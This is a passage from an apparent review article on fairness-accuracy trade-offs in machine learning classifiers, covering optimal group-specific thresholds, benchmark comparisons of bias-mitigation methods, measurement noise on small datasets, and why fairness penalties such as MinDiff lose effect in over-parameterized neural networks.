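Under demographic parity, the best rule applies a risk threshold within each group, though the threshold can differ between groups. Suppose a rule accepts someone in group B with a true risk of 0.4 and rejects someone else in group B with a true risk of 0.7. The expected number of errors on these two people is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Swapping the decisions leaves group B's selection rate unchanged and cuts the expected errors to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A rule that allows such a swap can't be the best one, so the best rule accepts people in each group from the highest risk downwards.

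Under equal opportunity, the exchange must instead preserve the number of true positives. Each person accepted at a risk of 0.4 contributes 0.4 expected true positives. Replacing these people with four sevenths as many at a risk of 0.7 keeps the expected true positives the same, but lowers the expected false positives from 0.6 to 0.17 per person replaced.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use exchanges of this kind to prove a more general theorem. Earlier proofs mostly dealt with full equality, but theirs covers every level of slack and other aims, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Because the theorem covers all possible decision rules, the resulting fairness-accuracy frontier applies equally to pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, and a constrained training method can at best reach it.

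Their theorem implies that, under some criteria, the best rule may accept the people below a threshold and reject those above it. Suppose accepted people in every group must be equally likely to be qualified. A rule can lower the figure for the group that is ahead by accepting its least promising members. This can be the mathematically optimal way to comply, but few people would call it fair. The problem does not arise for demographic parity or equal opportunity, where the best rule always starts with the people most likely to be qualified within each group.

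Equalised odds needs a separate argument because it fixes two rates in each group. Hardt and colleagues start with any fair rule that uses all the features and build a new rule from it. When a person arrives, the new rule picks someone at random from the same group with the same true risk and applies the original rule to that substitute. Both people are equally likely to have a positive label, so the group's error rates stay the same. The new rule is therefore as fair and accurate as the original, but it uses only the risk and the group. Alabdulmohsin (2020) proved a related result in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* under weaker assumptions, including for data in which many people share the same risk. The rule may then have to decide at random among people exactly on the threshold.

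### Formulas for the thresholds

For two groups, the best thresholds have a simple form. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derived them for demographic parity at any chosen slack. If the ordinary model selects group A more often, the thresholds are:

group A: ½ + t / (2p_A)

group B: ½ − t / (2p_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population, and t grows as the slack shrinks. If group A makes up 80% of the population and t is 0.08, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.30. The smaller group's threshold moves further because changing its selection rate by one percentage point affects fewer people and so causes fewer errors. Their method, FairBayes, estimates the risks with any ordinary model and finds t by a one-dimensional search. If the gap is already within the slack, it sets t to zero and leaves the model unchanged.

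*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives the equal opportunity thresholds as 1/(2 − λ/q_A) for group A and 1/(2 + λ/q_B) for group B. Here q_A and q_B are the shares of the whole population who are qualified members of each group, and λ serves the same purpose as t. In the example with 200 applicants, these shares are 0.30 and 0.15, so a λ of 0.06 gives thresholds of about 0.56 and 0.42.

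Sharma and colleagues use these formulas to estimate the frontier itself. They need only each person's group and probability of a positive label, with no features or further training. On real datasets, the estimated frontier generally showed lower error than competing methods at the same gap. Developers can use such an estimate to see how much any new method could still gain. But the estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities, and on Adult these came from a logistic model, which may be wrong about some people.

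### When the scores are not good enough

Developers don't know the true risks, but Hardt and colleagues proved that they can use estimated scores if these are close enough to the true risks. Let d be the largest difference, across all thresholds, groups and labels, between the share of people whose estimated score is above the threshold and the share whose true risk is above it. The best thresholds on the estimated score then have an expected loss at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best fair rule.

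If d is one percentage point, the extra loss is at most 2.8 points. That bound is reassuring in principle, but it is larger than the accuracy differences between most of the competing methods on ACSIncome, and it depends on true risks that nobody can observe. The theorem makes Cruz and Hardt's result unsurprising, but only the experiments could show that the scores were good enough in practice.

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case where correcting a classifier after training fails completely. Half of all people have a positive label. Group membership matches the label 90% of the time, and a single feature X matches it 80% of the time, independently of the group once the label is known. A classifier trained for the fewest errors ignores X and predicts from the group alone, so no later correction to its output can tell two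 members of the same group apart. The only way to equalise error rates is then to treat everyone alike, which is no more accurate than a coin toss. A classifier that used only X would satisfy equalised odds and be right 80% of the time. The example also works with other percentages.

The failure depends on the first model giving a bare yes or no. If it had estimated the true risk, the information in X would have survived:

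| Group | X | True risk | Decision at 0.5 for everyone | Decision at 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | Accept | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | Accept | Reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | Reject | Accept |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | Reject | Reject |

A single threshold reproduces the group column, while group-specific thresholds reproduce X, which is the best fair classifier.

Correcting a model after training can fail even when the model outputs probability scores. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues allow the model to use only one feature. It again picks group membership, so its scores contain no other information and adjusting the thresholds can't help. A severely simplified model is therefore a poor starting point for later correction. Woodworth and colleagues proposed applying a fairness constraint while training on one half of the data, then using the other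 half to correct the remaining unfairness.

Cruz and Hardt found no such failure in any of their 11 scenarios. They think this is because boosted trees probably come close to the true risk on tables of survey answers. They suggest the approach may fail first on smaller datasets such as MEPS.

### Common mistakes in setting thresholds

A developer can also spoil good scores by choosing the thresholds badly. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's thresholding tool to eight evaluations, including one on a sample of 100,000 census records on income. In several of them, the tool widened the measured gap.

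With boosted trees, the gap in selection rates on the census data rose from 30 to 37 percentage points because some groups were tiny. The test data included only five people recorded as Alaska Native, so changing one decision moved that group's rate by 20 points. Among groups with at least 30 people in the test data, the gap fell from 30 points to 8. Leaving out the smallest groups makes the measurement more reliable, but then nobody has checked how the model treats them.

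Another mistake is to choose thresholds using the records that trained the model. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them differ greatly from its scores on new people. On MEPS, thresholds chosen this way widened a random forest's gap from 9 to 25 points. When Narla chose them using held-out records, the gap fell from 9 to 4. Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems by using a separate validation set and large groups.

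Three of the four models that were already nearly fair, with starting gaps below five points, ended with larger gaps, although the changes were small. In a set of farm loans, for example, the gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points with boosted trees. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but there is little to gain from forcing exact equality on a model whose gap is already acceptable, which is another reason to allow a small gap.

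Narla's consumer loan data show that a model can flag income groups at nearly equal rates and still perform badly. Before the correction, the model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely to default 2.8 times as often as the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%, when only 20% defaulted. The tool chose thresholds that weight errors on defaulters and non-defaulters equally, whereas the original model minimised total errors. Narla didn't separate the effect of this new objective from that of the fairness correction.

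### Images and other criteria

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and equalised odds, but some later work supports their conclusion beyond those conditions. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on artificial records generated to reveal little about any real person. Post-processing again gave better trade-offs than changing the data or the training, even without real records for calibration. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) extends post-processing to several fairness constraints at once and tests it on COMPAS and on ACSIncome with two and five groups.

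The main evidence on the other side comes from *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026), which compared FairBayes thresholds with in-processing methods for demographic parity on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. Two of the in-processing methods, EPO and FairBiNN, train a separate neural network for each trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In each cell below, the first figure rises with the quality of a method's best combinations of accuracy and gap, so higher is better. The second rises when a method produces poor combinations, so lower is better.

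| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | FairBayes thresholds | New method plus thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.82 / 0.23 |
| UTKFace | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.89 / 0.26 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.86 / 0.10 |
| Adult | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.82 / 0.14 |

On the first measure, at least one of the two in-processing methods beat plain thresholds on both photograph sets and on COMPAS, but neither did on Adult. On the second, thresholds did better on all four datasets. The COMPAS results varied a lot over the five runs, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.08 for these three methods, so the difference there may be due to chance. FairBiNN's lead on UTKFace is more convincing.

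The last column shows Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, which combines the two approaches. It trains a network so that more people's scores fall close to the thresholds that would equalise selection rates, then applies such thresholds. This did better than plain thresholds on every dataset, although the difference on Adult was very small. The result suggests that fairness-aware training can produce scores better suited to thresholding, at least for images. But Sakata and Fukuchi did not unprocess the models, so part of the improvement could come from more accurate scores. Their results are a reason not to extend the conclusion about survey data to photographs, but they are much weaker evidence against that conclusion for surveys.

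### Decisions made without the group

Unlike many constrained models, group-specific thresholds require the agency to know each person's group when it decides. Cruz and Hardt did not restrict their comparison to models that decide without this information, so their result doesn't show which method is best when the agency doesn't know the group or may not use it.

The best rule in that case is still a kind of threshold. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the threshold then varies with each person's estimated probability of belonging to each group. With the demographic parity thresholds from the earlier example, 0.55 for group A and 0.30 for group B, someone with an 80% chance of belonging to group B would face a threshold of 0.35. A developer can also build this rule after ordinary training by fitting a second model that predicts the group.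 *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) also derives optimal post-processing rules with and without access to the group.

Constrained training can produce different thresholds for different groups even when the model has no access to the protected characteristic. Wilms and Heitz describe an in-processing method that did this through correlated features. Removing the group from the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a constrained model treats people with the same risk alike. It may only make the difference in treatment harder to see, and less accurately targeted when those features suggest the wrong group.

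## Studies that count successes and failures across many datasets

Cruz and Hardt looked for the best combination of accuracy and fairness each method could reach. Other large comparisons count how often a method improves on ordinary training at all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 fairness methods and found that they significantly improved fairness in only 46% of cases (*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, 2022).

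Three other comparisons help explain that figure. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) tested 18 versions of 13 methods. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) ran 45,079 experiments on in-processing methods alone. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) is a benchmark that lets developers compare methods under the conditions of their own problem.

Many of the in-processing methods in these studies use fairness penalties or adversarial training instead of constraints. In adversarial training, a second model learns to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and the first model learns to make that prediction harder.

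| Study | Penalties | Adversarial training | True constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Prejudice Remover | Adversarial Debiasing | Meta Fair Classifier |
| Islam and colleagues | None | One method | Covariance constraint, Meta Fair Classifier, subgroup constraint, high-confidence constraint |
| Han and colleagues | Three gap penalties, Prejudice Remover, HSIC | Adversarial Debiasing, LAFTR | None |
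| Defrance and colleagues | Prejudice Remover, two Fairret penalties | LAFTR | Exponentiated gradient |

The covariance constraint is Zafar's, and exponentiated gradient is the reductions approach. The Meta Fair Classifier rewrites a fairness criterion as a set of linear constraints and solves the problem with Lagrange multipliers. The subgroup constraint keeps the false positive rates of many small groups close to the overall rate. The high-confidence constraint calculates a high-probability upper bound on a model's violation for new people and accepts the model only if that bound is within the limit.

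### Improvement in about half of cases

Chen and colleagues used five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank and a medical survey. Three of these have two protected characteristics, which makes eight tasks. They combined each task with seven kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and four neural networks, and applied nearly every fairness method to every combination. They ran each of the 938 applications 50 times with new random splits of the data, then tested whether the results differed significantly from those of 50 ordinary models.

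| Gap between groups | Share of applications in which it shrank significantly |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | 59% |
| True positive rate | 52% |
| Average of the true and false positive rate gaps | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 24% |

Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of applications. On average across the 11 performance measures, scores fell significantly in 53% of applications, and most of those declines were large relative to the variation between runs.

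Fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of individual runs. This figure counts single runs without a significance test and leaves out the gap in overall error rates, so it isn't a subset of the other figures.

Chen and colleagues judged the runs that traded accuracy for fairness by comparing them with a deliberately crude procedure. It takes an ordinary model's predictions and replaces a random 10% of them with the most common label, then 20%, and so on. At 100%, everyone gets the same prediction, which closes most of the gaps but makes the model useless. A fairness method should lose less accuracy than this for the same reduction in the gap. Reweighting the training data did so, or improved both accuracy and fairness, in 77% of runs. The worst method, a form of post-processing, reduced both accuracy and fairness in 68% of runs.

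The next table shows the in-processing methods, with reweighting for comparison. The ranks are averages among the 17 methods, and lower is better. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the method had the best trade-off, including ties.

| Method | Type | Rank, accuracy | Rank, selection rate gap | Rank, true positive rate gap | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice Remover | Penalty | 7 | 6 | 8 | 18% |
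| Adversarial Debiasing | Adversarial | 5 | 10 | 13 | 16% |
| Meta Fair Classifier, for selection rates | Constraint | 13 | 7 | 4 | 17% |
| Meta Fair Classifier, for false discovery rates | Constraint | 14 | 10 | 7 | 8% |
| Reweighting | Pre-processing | 4 | 5 | 7 | 13% |

Prejudice Remover was the only in-processing method that significantly improved fairness in more than half of its cases. The constraint on selection rates did well on the true positive rate gap but greatly reduced accuracy. Nearly all its wins came on German Credit, where it had the best trade-off in 63% of comparisons by sex and 67% by age. On the other six tasks, its share was never above 7%.

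The other version of the Meta Fair Classifier limits the gap in false discovery rates, meaning the share of accepted people who turn out to be unqualified. None of the four gaps in the count measures this, so this version's poor result doesn't show that it exceeded its limit. The count is a weak test of constraints because it includes only one constrained method, and half the evidence on that method comes from a version whose criterion the study didn't measure.

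The significance tests also call for some caution because the 50 splits reuse the same records, so the runs aren't independent. With 50 runs on each side, even a small change can be statistically significant. The percentages measure how often a method moved the gap in the right direction on these datasets, but give little indication of how far it moved.

These tallies also don't show who gained, because a smaller gap counts as an improvement even if it comes entirely from levelling down. *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022), which tested 60 combinations of fairness methods on four datasets, also looked at individual groups. According to the summary in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), the methods could harm groups, especially the privileged one. Combining several methods gave smaller gaps than using one, but generally reduced accuracy further.

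### Effects on other metrics

Some of the failures that Chen and colleagues counted come from judging a method on a metric it doesn't target. Reject option classification, a post-processing method, changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The version that targets selection rates worsened both accuracy and the selection rate gap in only 1.3% of runs. The same version worsened both accuracy and the average gap in true and false positive rates in 22.6% of runs.

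Chen and colleagues found that changes in the gap in overall error rates had a weak negative correlation with changes in the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. Methods that close those three gaps by making decisions more uniform can widen the error rate gap. For example, if the model for the 200 applicants in the first section rejected everyone, the three gaps would all be zero. But the model would be wrong about 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the error rate gap would rise from 1 point to 30.

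Islam and colleagues compared fairness methods with ordinary logistic regression on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. Every method improved the metric it targeted, but its effect on other metrics was unpredictable. Some methods overcorrected and left the previously disadvantaged group slightly ahead.

The loss of accuracy depended on how far the baseline was from meeting the criterion. On Adult, ordinary logistic regression had a large disparity in selection rates but small ones in true and false positive rates. Methods for equal selection rates lost much more accuracy there than most methods for equalised odds, probably because they had to change many more decisions. The exception was a version of Zafar's method that limits the loss of accuracy directly. On COMPAS and German Credit, the baseline's disparities did not differ in this way between metrics, and the two kinds of method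 lost similar amounts of accuracy. A developer can therefore roughly estimate the loss of accuracy by measuring the baseline's gap before choosing a constraint.

Islam and colleagues also included a causal measure, which estimates how much the rate of positive predictions would change if everyone's sex or race were different. It includes indirect effects, such as the effect of sex on income through occupation. Methods designed to reduce causal effects consistently improved this measure. The other methods, including the constraints, often made it worse, particularly the direct effect, which doesn't pass through other features. A model can thus reach equal selection rates while depending more directly on group membership.

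In these experiments, post-processing was on average 2% to 5% less accurate than pre-processing or in-processing methods with the same target. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, but the post-processing method for equalised odds started from yes-or-no predictions and aimed for exact equality. It therefore could not use the information in the scores or allow small differences between groups, the two advantages that made thresholds so effective on the survey data.

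Post-processing did better when the training data contained errors. Islam and colleagues corrupted the COMPAS records of half the African-American defendants and a tenth of the others, for example by swapping age with number of prior convictions. In their worst cases, most pre-processing and in-processing methods lost 5% to 10% of their accuracy. Methods for equal selection rates mostly stayed within 5% of their earlier fairness score, while those for equal error rates lost 8% to 20%. That difference makes sense because only error rates depend on whether the predictions are right.

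### Steady penalties and erratic adversaries

Han and colleagues tested whether a developer can control the gap in selection rates by changing the weight on a fairness term. They used small neural networks on tables of data and larger ones on photographs. With most methods, a larger weight produced a smaller gap and lower accuracy, so a developer could choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

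Adversarial Debiasing was the exception, with no consistent relationship between the weight and the gap. This is likely because the size of the correction depends on how well the second model guesses people's groups, which changes throughout training. LAFTR, the other adversarial method, had the most stable fairness results during training of any method in the study.

HSIC, a penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, achieved the best trade-off. The criterion compares whole distributions, so it can detect dependence between predictions and group membership that covariance misses. HSIC performed better on tabular data than on photographs.

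Changing the weight did not affect the difference in selection rates on a set of online comments that the models classified as toxic or not, though it did change the ratio of those rates. On tables and photographs, the gap fluctuated much more than accuracy during training, so the result depended on when training stopped. Han and colleagues got steadier gaps by lowering the learning rate in stages and stopping once it was very small.

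### Datasets without a stable gap

A dataset is a poor test of a fairness method if ordinary models trained on it have no reliable gap between groups. Han and colleagues trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset, with different splits and random seeds. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Dataset and groups | Selection rate gap | True positive rate gap | Suitable test? |
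|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | Yes |
| Adult, race | 12.2 ± 0.7 | 8.8 ± 2.9 | Yes |
| COMPAS, sex | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 4.7 | Yes |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 | Yes |
| ACSIncome, race | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 6.2 ± 0.5 | Yes |
| German Credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | No |
| German Credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 8.3 ± 6.1 | No |
| Bank, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 6.2 ± 4.9 | No |
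| ACSEmployment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | No |
| ACSMobility, race | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | No |

The two survey tasks at the bottom have almost no gap to remove. The gaps in German Credit and Bank vary too much from run to run.

Most of the variation on German Credit comes from its size. If a researcher holds out 30% of the 1,000 records for testing, the test set contains about 93 women and 207 men. With about three quarters of applicants accepted, the standard error of the difference between the two selection rates is:

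√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/93 + 1/207)) ≈ 5.4 points

Researchers usually report the gap as an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction count as unfairness. Even a model that treated men and women identically would show an average gap of about 4 points on test sets of this size. Much of the measured 7.4 points could therefore be noise, and a fairness method can appear to succeed or fail depending on how the data are split. For Adult, whose test set has more than 13,000 people, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.8 points.

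Three of the eight tasks in Chen and colleagues' count are German Credit by sex, German Credit by age and Bank by age. The 50 repetitions average out some of the noise but can't add information about people who aren't in the data. The Meta Fair Classifier's good results came almost entirely from German Credit, so they are weak evidence for constraints.

COMPAS has a large and fairly stable gap, but studies use different versions of the dataset. Chen and colleagues used 6,167 records, Islam and colleagues 7,214, and Zafar and colleagues 5,278. Zafar and colleagues compared black with white defendants, while Islam and colleagues compared African-American defendants with everyone else. The number of features ranged from 3 (Islam and colleagues) to 405 (Han and colleagues). The difference between a gap of 10 points in one paper and 18 in another may come from these choices rather than the methods.

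The labels are also a problem. Islam and colleagues note the criticism that COMPAS relied on historical arrest data, even though police watch some populations more closely than others. If arrests are a biased measure of offending, a model with equal error rates on these labels could still have unequal error rates in predicting actual offences.

Adult is the most dependable of the three datasets for measuring whether a method can shrink a gap, because it is large and its selection rate gap barely changes between runs. However, Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported for Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers, which they attribute to how researchers prepared and split the data. Most constraints in the experiments described so far changed accuracy by much less than that, so comparing figures across papers is unreliable even on Adult. The records also come from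 the 1994 census, so they are weak evidence about incomes now.

### How the setting changes the ranking

Defrance and colleagues argue that searching for the best method on each dataset has little practical value because methods solve different versions of the problem. They note that methods differ in the stage at which they act, how they define groups, which fairness criterion each is meant to satisfy, and whether they work on final decisions or on scores.

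The definition of groups can decide whether there is any gap at all. Suppose a model makes these decisions about four groups of equal size:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% selected | 60% selected | 50% |
| Black | 60% selected | 40% selected | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can exactly satisfy one constraint on race and another on sex while selecting Black women and white men at a rate 20 points below that of Black men and white women. A method that handles combinations of characteristics has a harder task than one that considers race and sex separately, so it will probably lose more accuracy, but that doesn't make it a worse method. Combinations also produce small groups, so the results for them are as noisy as those on the German Credit dataset.

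The last difference matters because a method can equalise average scores without equalising decisions, as the covariance constraint did. Exponentiated gradient works on final decisions, while Prejudice Remover and the Fairret penalties work on scores. Fair scores matter when a caseworker sees the score, and fair decisions matter when a system automatically accepts everyone above a threshold. A benchmark that measures fairness only in scores or only in decisions favours the methods designed for that measure.

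Defrance and colleagues report results separately for seven fairness criteria, three ways of defining groups and two kinds of output. They also include a set of 856 school records with two labels for each student, a human guess and the actual outcome. They can train on the biased guesses and test on the actual outcomes, so losing accuracy on the guesses doesn't automatically count against a method.

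In Chen and colleagues' results, a method's ranking could change greatly with the fairness metric and the dataset. A pre-processing method that hides group membership ranked first of 17 on the selection rate gap but fifteenth on the gap in overall error rates. Prejudice Remover had the best trade-off in 54% of comparisons on COMPAS by race but in none on Adult by race. The most successful method overall came first, or tied for first, in only 30% of comparisons.

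### Variation between training runs

Many papers report the result of one trained model, or the average of a handful. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods on many datasets and repeatedly changed which records were in the training and test sets. The fairness results were sensitive to these changes, and the researchers concluded that such methods might be more brittle than previously thought. Islam and colleagues disagree in part, because they found little variation across training sets for most methods, with a few outliers, but they used only three datasets.

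Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, asked how often a different training sample would change the decision about the same person. They resampled the training data 101 times, trained a model on each sample and compared the predictions for every person in the test set. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

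Here B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are how many of them predict a negative and a positive label. If all 101 models agree, self-consistency is 1. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the person's result depends on which model the developer happened to train.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5. These proportions were almost the same for both racial groups. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women. A fairness constraint limits only group-level rates, so a model can satisfy it even if many individual decisions are close to arbitrary.

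Cooper and colleagues then combined the models. Their simple version takes a majority vote but classifies a person only if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree. The second version first replaces each model with a group of models that takes its own majority vote, which makes the predictions more consistent and leaves fewer people unclassified. Neither version uses a fairness method. The table shows the reported gaps in percentage points.

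| Dataset and model | Gap | Single models, average | Simple version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | False negative rate, by sex | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, random forest | False negative rate, by ethnicity | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | False positive rate, by race | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Researchers have concluded that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, and that the Adult dataset is one of only two exceptions. If so, many published improvements in fairness would be corrections of random variation.

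The table supports this less well than it first appears. In half of the comparisons, the gap for the combined models was larger than the average for single models. The figures for the combined models also leave out everyone they left unclassified. On the Adult dataset, the simple version had an error rate of 8% on the people it classified, but its predictions would have been wrong for almost 40% of the others. Someone still has to decide those cases, and the gap could be larger among them.

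Random variation also can't explain a gap that persists in the average of many runs. The true positive rate gap that Han and colleagues measured over ten runs was five times its standard deviation. Zafar and colleagues found an 18-point gap in false positive rates on COMPAS over five splits. Part of the difference between that gap and the 2.1 points in the table may come from the set-up, because Cooper and colleagues didn't use race as a feature and compared white defendants with all others.

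Another possible explanation is the way the rates were calculated. Cooper and colleagues define the false negative rate as a share of people with a positive label, but their figures look more like shares of the whole group. For single random forests on Adult, they report false negative rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. The neural network that Han and colleagues trained on Adult missed about 40% of people with high incomes, judging by its accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall). A random forest with an error rate of 17% is unlikely to miss as few as Cooper and colleagues' figures suggest.

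About 11% of women and 31% of men in the data have high incomes. If the reported figures are shares of all women and all men, the forests missed about 48% of high-income women and 37% of high-income men. The gap would then be 11 points instead of 6, and women would be worse off instead of men. A similar conversion for COMPAS, using the shares of defendants who didn't reoffend in Zafar's version of the data, would change the gap from 2 points to roughly 10. This reading is inferred from the published numbers, but it fits the results of other studies much better.

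The finding about arbitrary decisions doesn't depend on how the error rates were calculated, because self-consistency doesn't use the labels. The finding means that comparing one constrained model with one ordinary model mixes the effect of the constraint with the effect of retraining. Researchers can separate the two effects by training both kinds of model many times on the same resampled data and comparing the average gaps. They can then check how many people's decisions changed by more than retraining alone would explain.

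## Neural networks trained with fairness terms

A neural network with enough parameters can fit its training data perfectly, and a fairness penalty that compares the groups' errors on that data then has no gap to reduce. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) found this problem in MinDiff, a penalty from a toolkit for Google's TensorFlow software. MinDiff narrowed the gap between groups in small networks but had almost no effect in large ones.

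### MinDiff in small and large networks

MinDiff aims for equal opportunity. It trains the network to minimise:

loss + w × MMD(scores of group A's positives, scores of group B's positives)

The positives are people whose true label is positive, and w is the penalty weight. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions. It is zero when both groups' scores have the same distribution, and it changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient-based training can reduce it.

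In the main test, networks had to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs. Only 15% of the people are blond, and 6% of those are men, so networks miss blond men far more often than blond women. Veldanda and colleagues trained one network design at several widths (the number of channels in its first block), ten times each. Networks with more than about 11 channels could fit all 162,770 training photographs. The gap below is the difference between the true positive rates for men and women on test data, in percentage points. The penalty weight is 1.5.

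| Width | Fits the training data? | Error, no penalty | Error, MinDiff | Gap, no penalty | Gap, MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 4.7% | 5.5% | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 7 | No | 5.1% | 5.5% | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| 9 | No | 5.3% | 5.5% | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | Yes | 5.5% | 5.7% | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 64 | Yes | 5.0% | 5.4% | 42.5 | 41.6 |

In the narrowest network, MinDiff cut the gap by 12 points, to 37, and raised the error rate by 0.7 points. In the widest, it cut the gap by one point, which is within the variation between runs. Even the narrowest network's result is modest, because the 95% interval around its 37-point gap runs from about 31 to 43 points, and the widest network had a gap of 42.5 points without MinDiff.

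The figures also don't show whether blond men benefited. The test set contains about 180 photographs of them, so recognising another 12% would correct about 21 errors. The rise in the error rate means about 145 more mistakes.

### Why the penalty switches off

A large network reached zero training loss after about 20,000 of its 48,000 training steps. By then it gave both blond men and blond women in the training data scores close to 1. Their score distributions matched, so the fairness penalty and its gradient were zero, and neither the loss nor the penalty trained the network to do better on other blond men. On test data, it still failed to identify blond men as blond far more often than it did blond women.

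Veldanda and colleagues expect the same of any method that compares errors between groups. They cite earlier experiments by Cherepanova and colleagues, in which penalties meant to enforce equal loss and equalised odds also failed in large networks.

Demographic parity doesn't have this problem because fitting the labels perfectly doesn't satisfy it. In the first section's example, a model that reproduced every label would still have a 30-point gap in selection rates, which the penalty could reduce.

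A network can meet demographic parity on the training data but fail to meet it on new people. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks on COMPAS with three penalties meant to equalize selection rates between groups. The gaps in these rates were larger on test data than on training data, especially when there were few training records. With some penalties, the difference between the test and training gaps was twice as large as with ordinary training.

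Their theory links the problem to group sizes. The bound on the difference between the training and test gaps grows with:

1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in each group. With 500 people in each group, the sum is 0.004, but with 900 in one and 100 in the other, it is 0.011. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label, such as blond men in CelebA.

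This suggested a simple remedy of drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training records and sex as the protected characteristic, balanced batches cut the test gap from 9.8 points to 0.8 with HSIC, the independence penalty that did best in Han and colleagues' benchmark. With Prejudice Remover, the gap fell only from 13.6 points to 12.6. The comparison omits accuracy, so part of the improvement could come from networks that predict nearly the same thing for everyone.

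### Early stopping, weight decay and flooding

If a perfect fit turns the penalty off, the obvious remedy is to prevent a perfect fit. Veldanda and colleagues tried three standard ways of doing this. Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Weight decay adds a term that grows with the size of the network's parameters. Flooding replaces the loss with:

|loss − b| + b

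While the loss is above b, training lowers it as usual. Below b, lowering the loss further would raise the total, so training raises the loss back toward b. The loss therefore stays near b, and the network keeps making some training errors for the penalty to act on.

To make the results comparable, Veldanda and colleagues set group-specific thresholds for each network that kept the gap within 10 points, then measured the network's test error. The MinDiff weight was again 1.5.

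| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| MinDiff | 6.4% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| MinDiff with weight decay of 0.001 | 5.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| MinDiff with early stopping | 6.4% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| MinDiff with flooding at 0.1 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

Flooding and early stopping lowered the widest network's error by more than a percentage point. But setting weight decay to 0.1 instead of 0.001 raised the error to 6.6%, and basing early stopping on the loss plus the penalty, instead of the loss alone, raised it to 6.8%. The best method also varied between datasets. On Waterbirds, a set of artificial images of birds against land or water, early stopping and weight decay worked well, while flooding helped only slightly.

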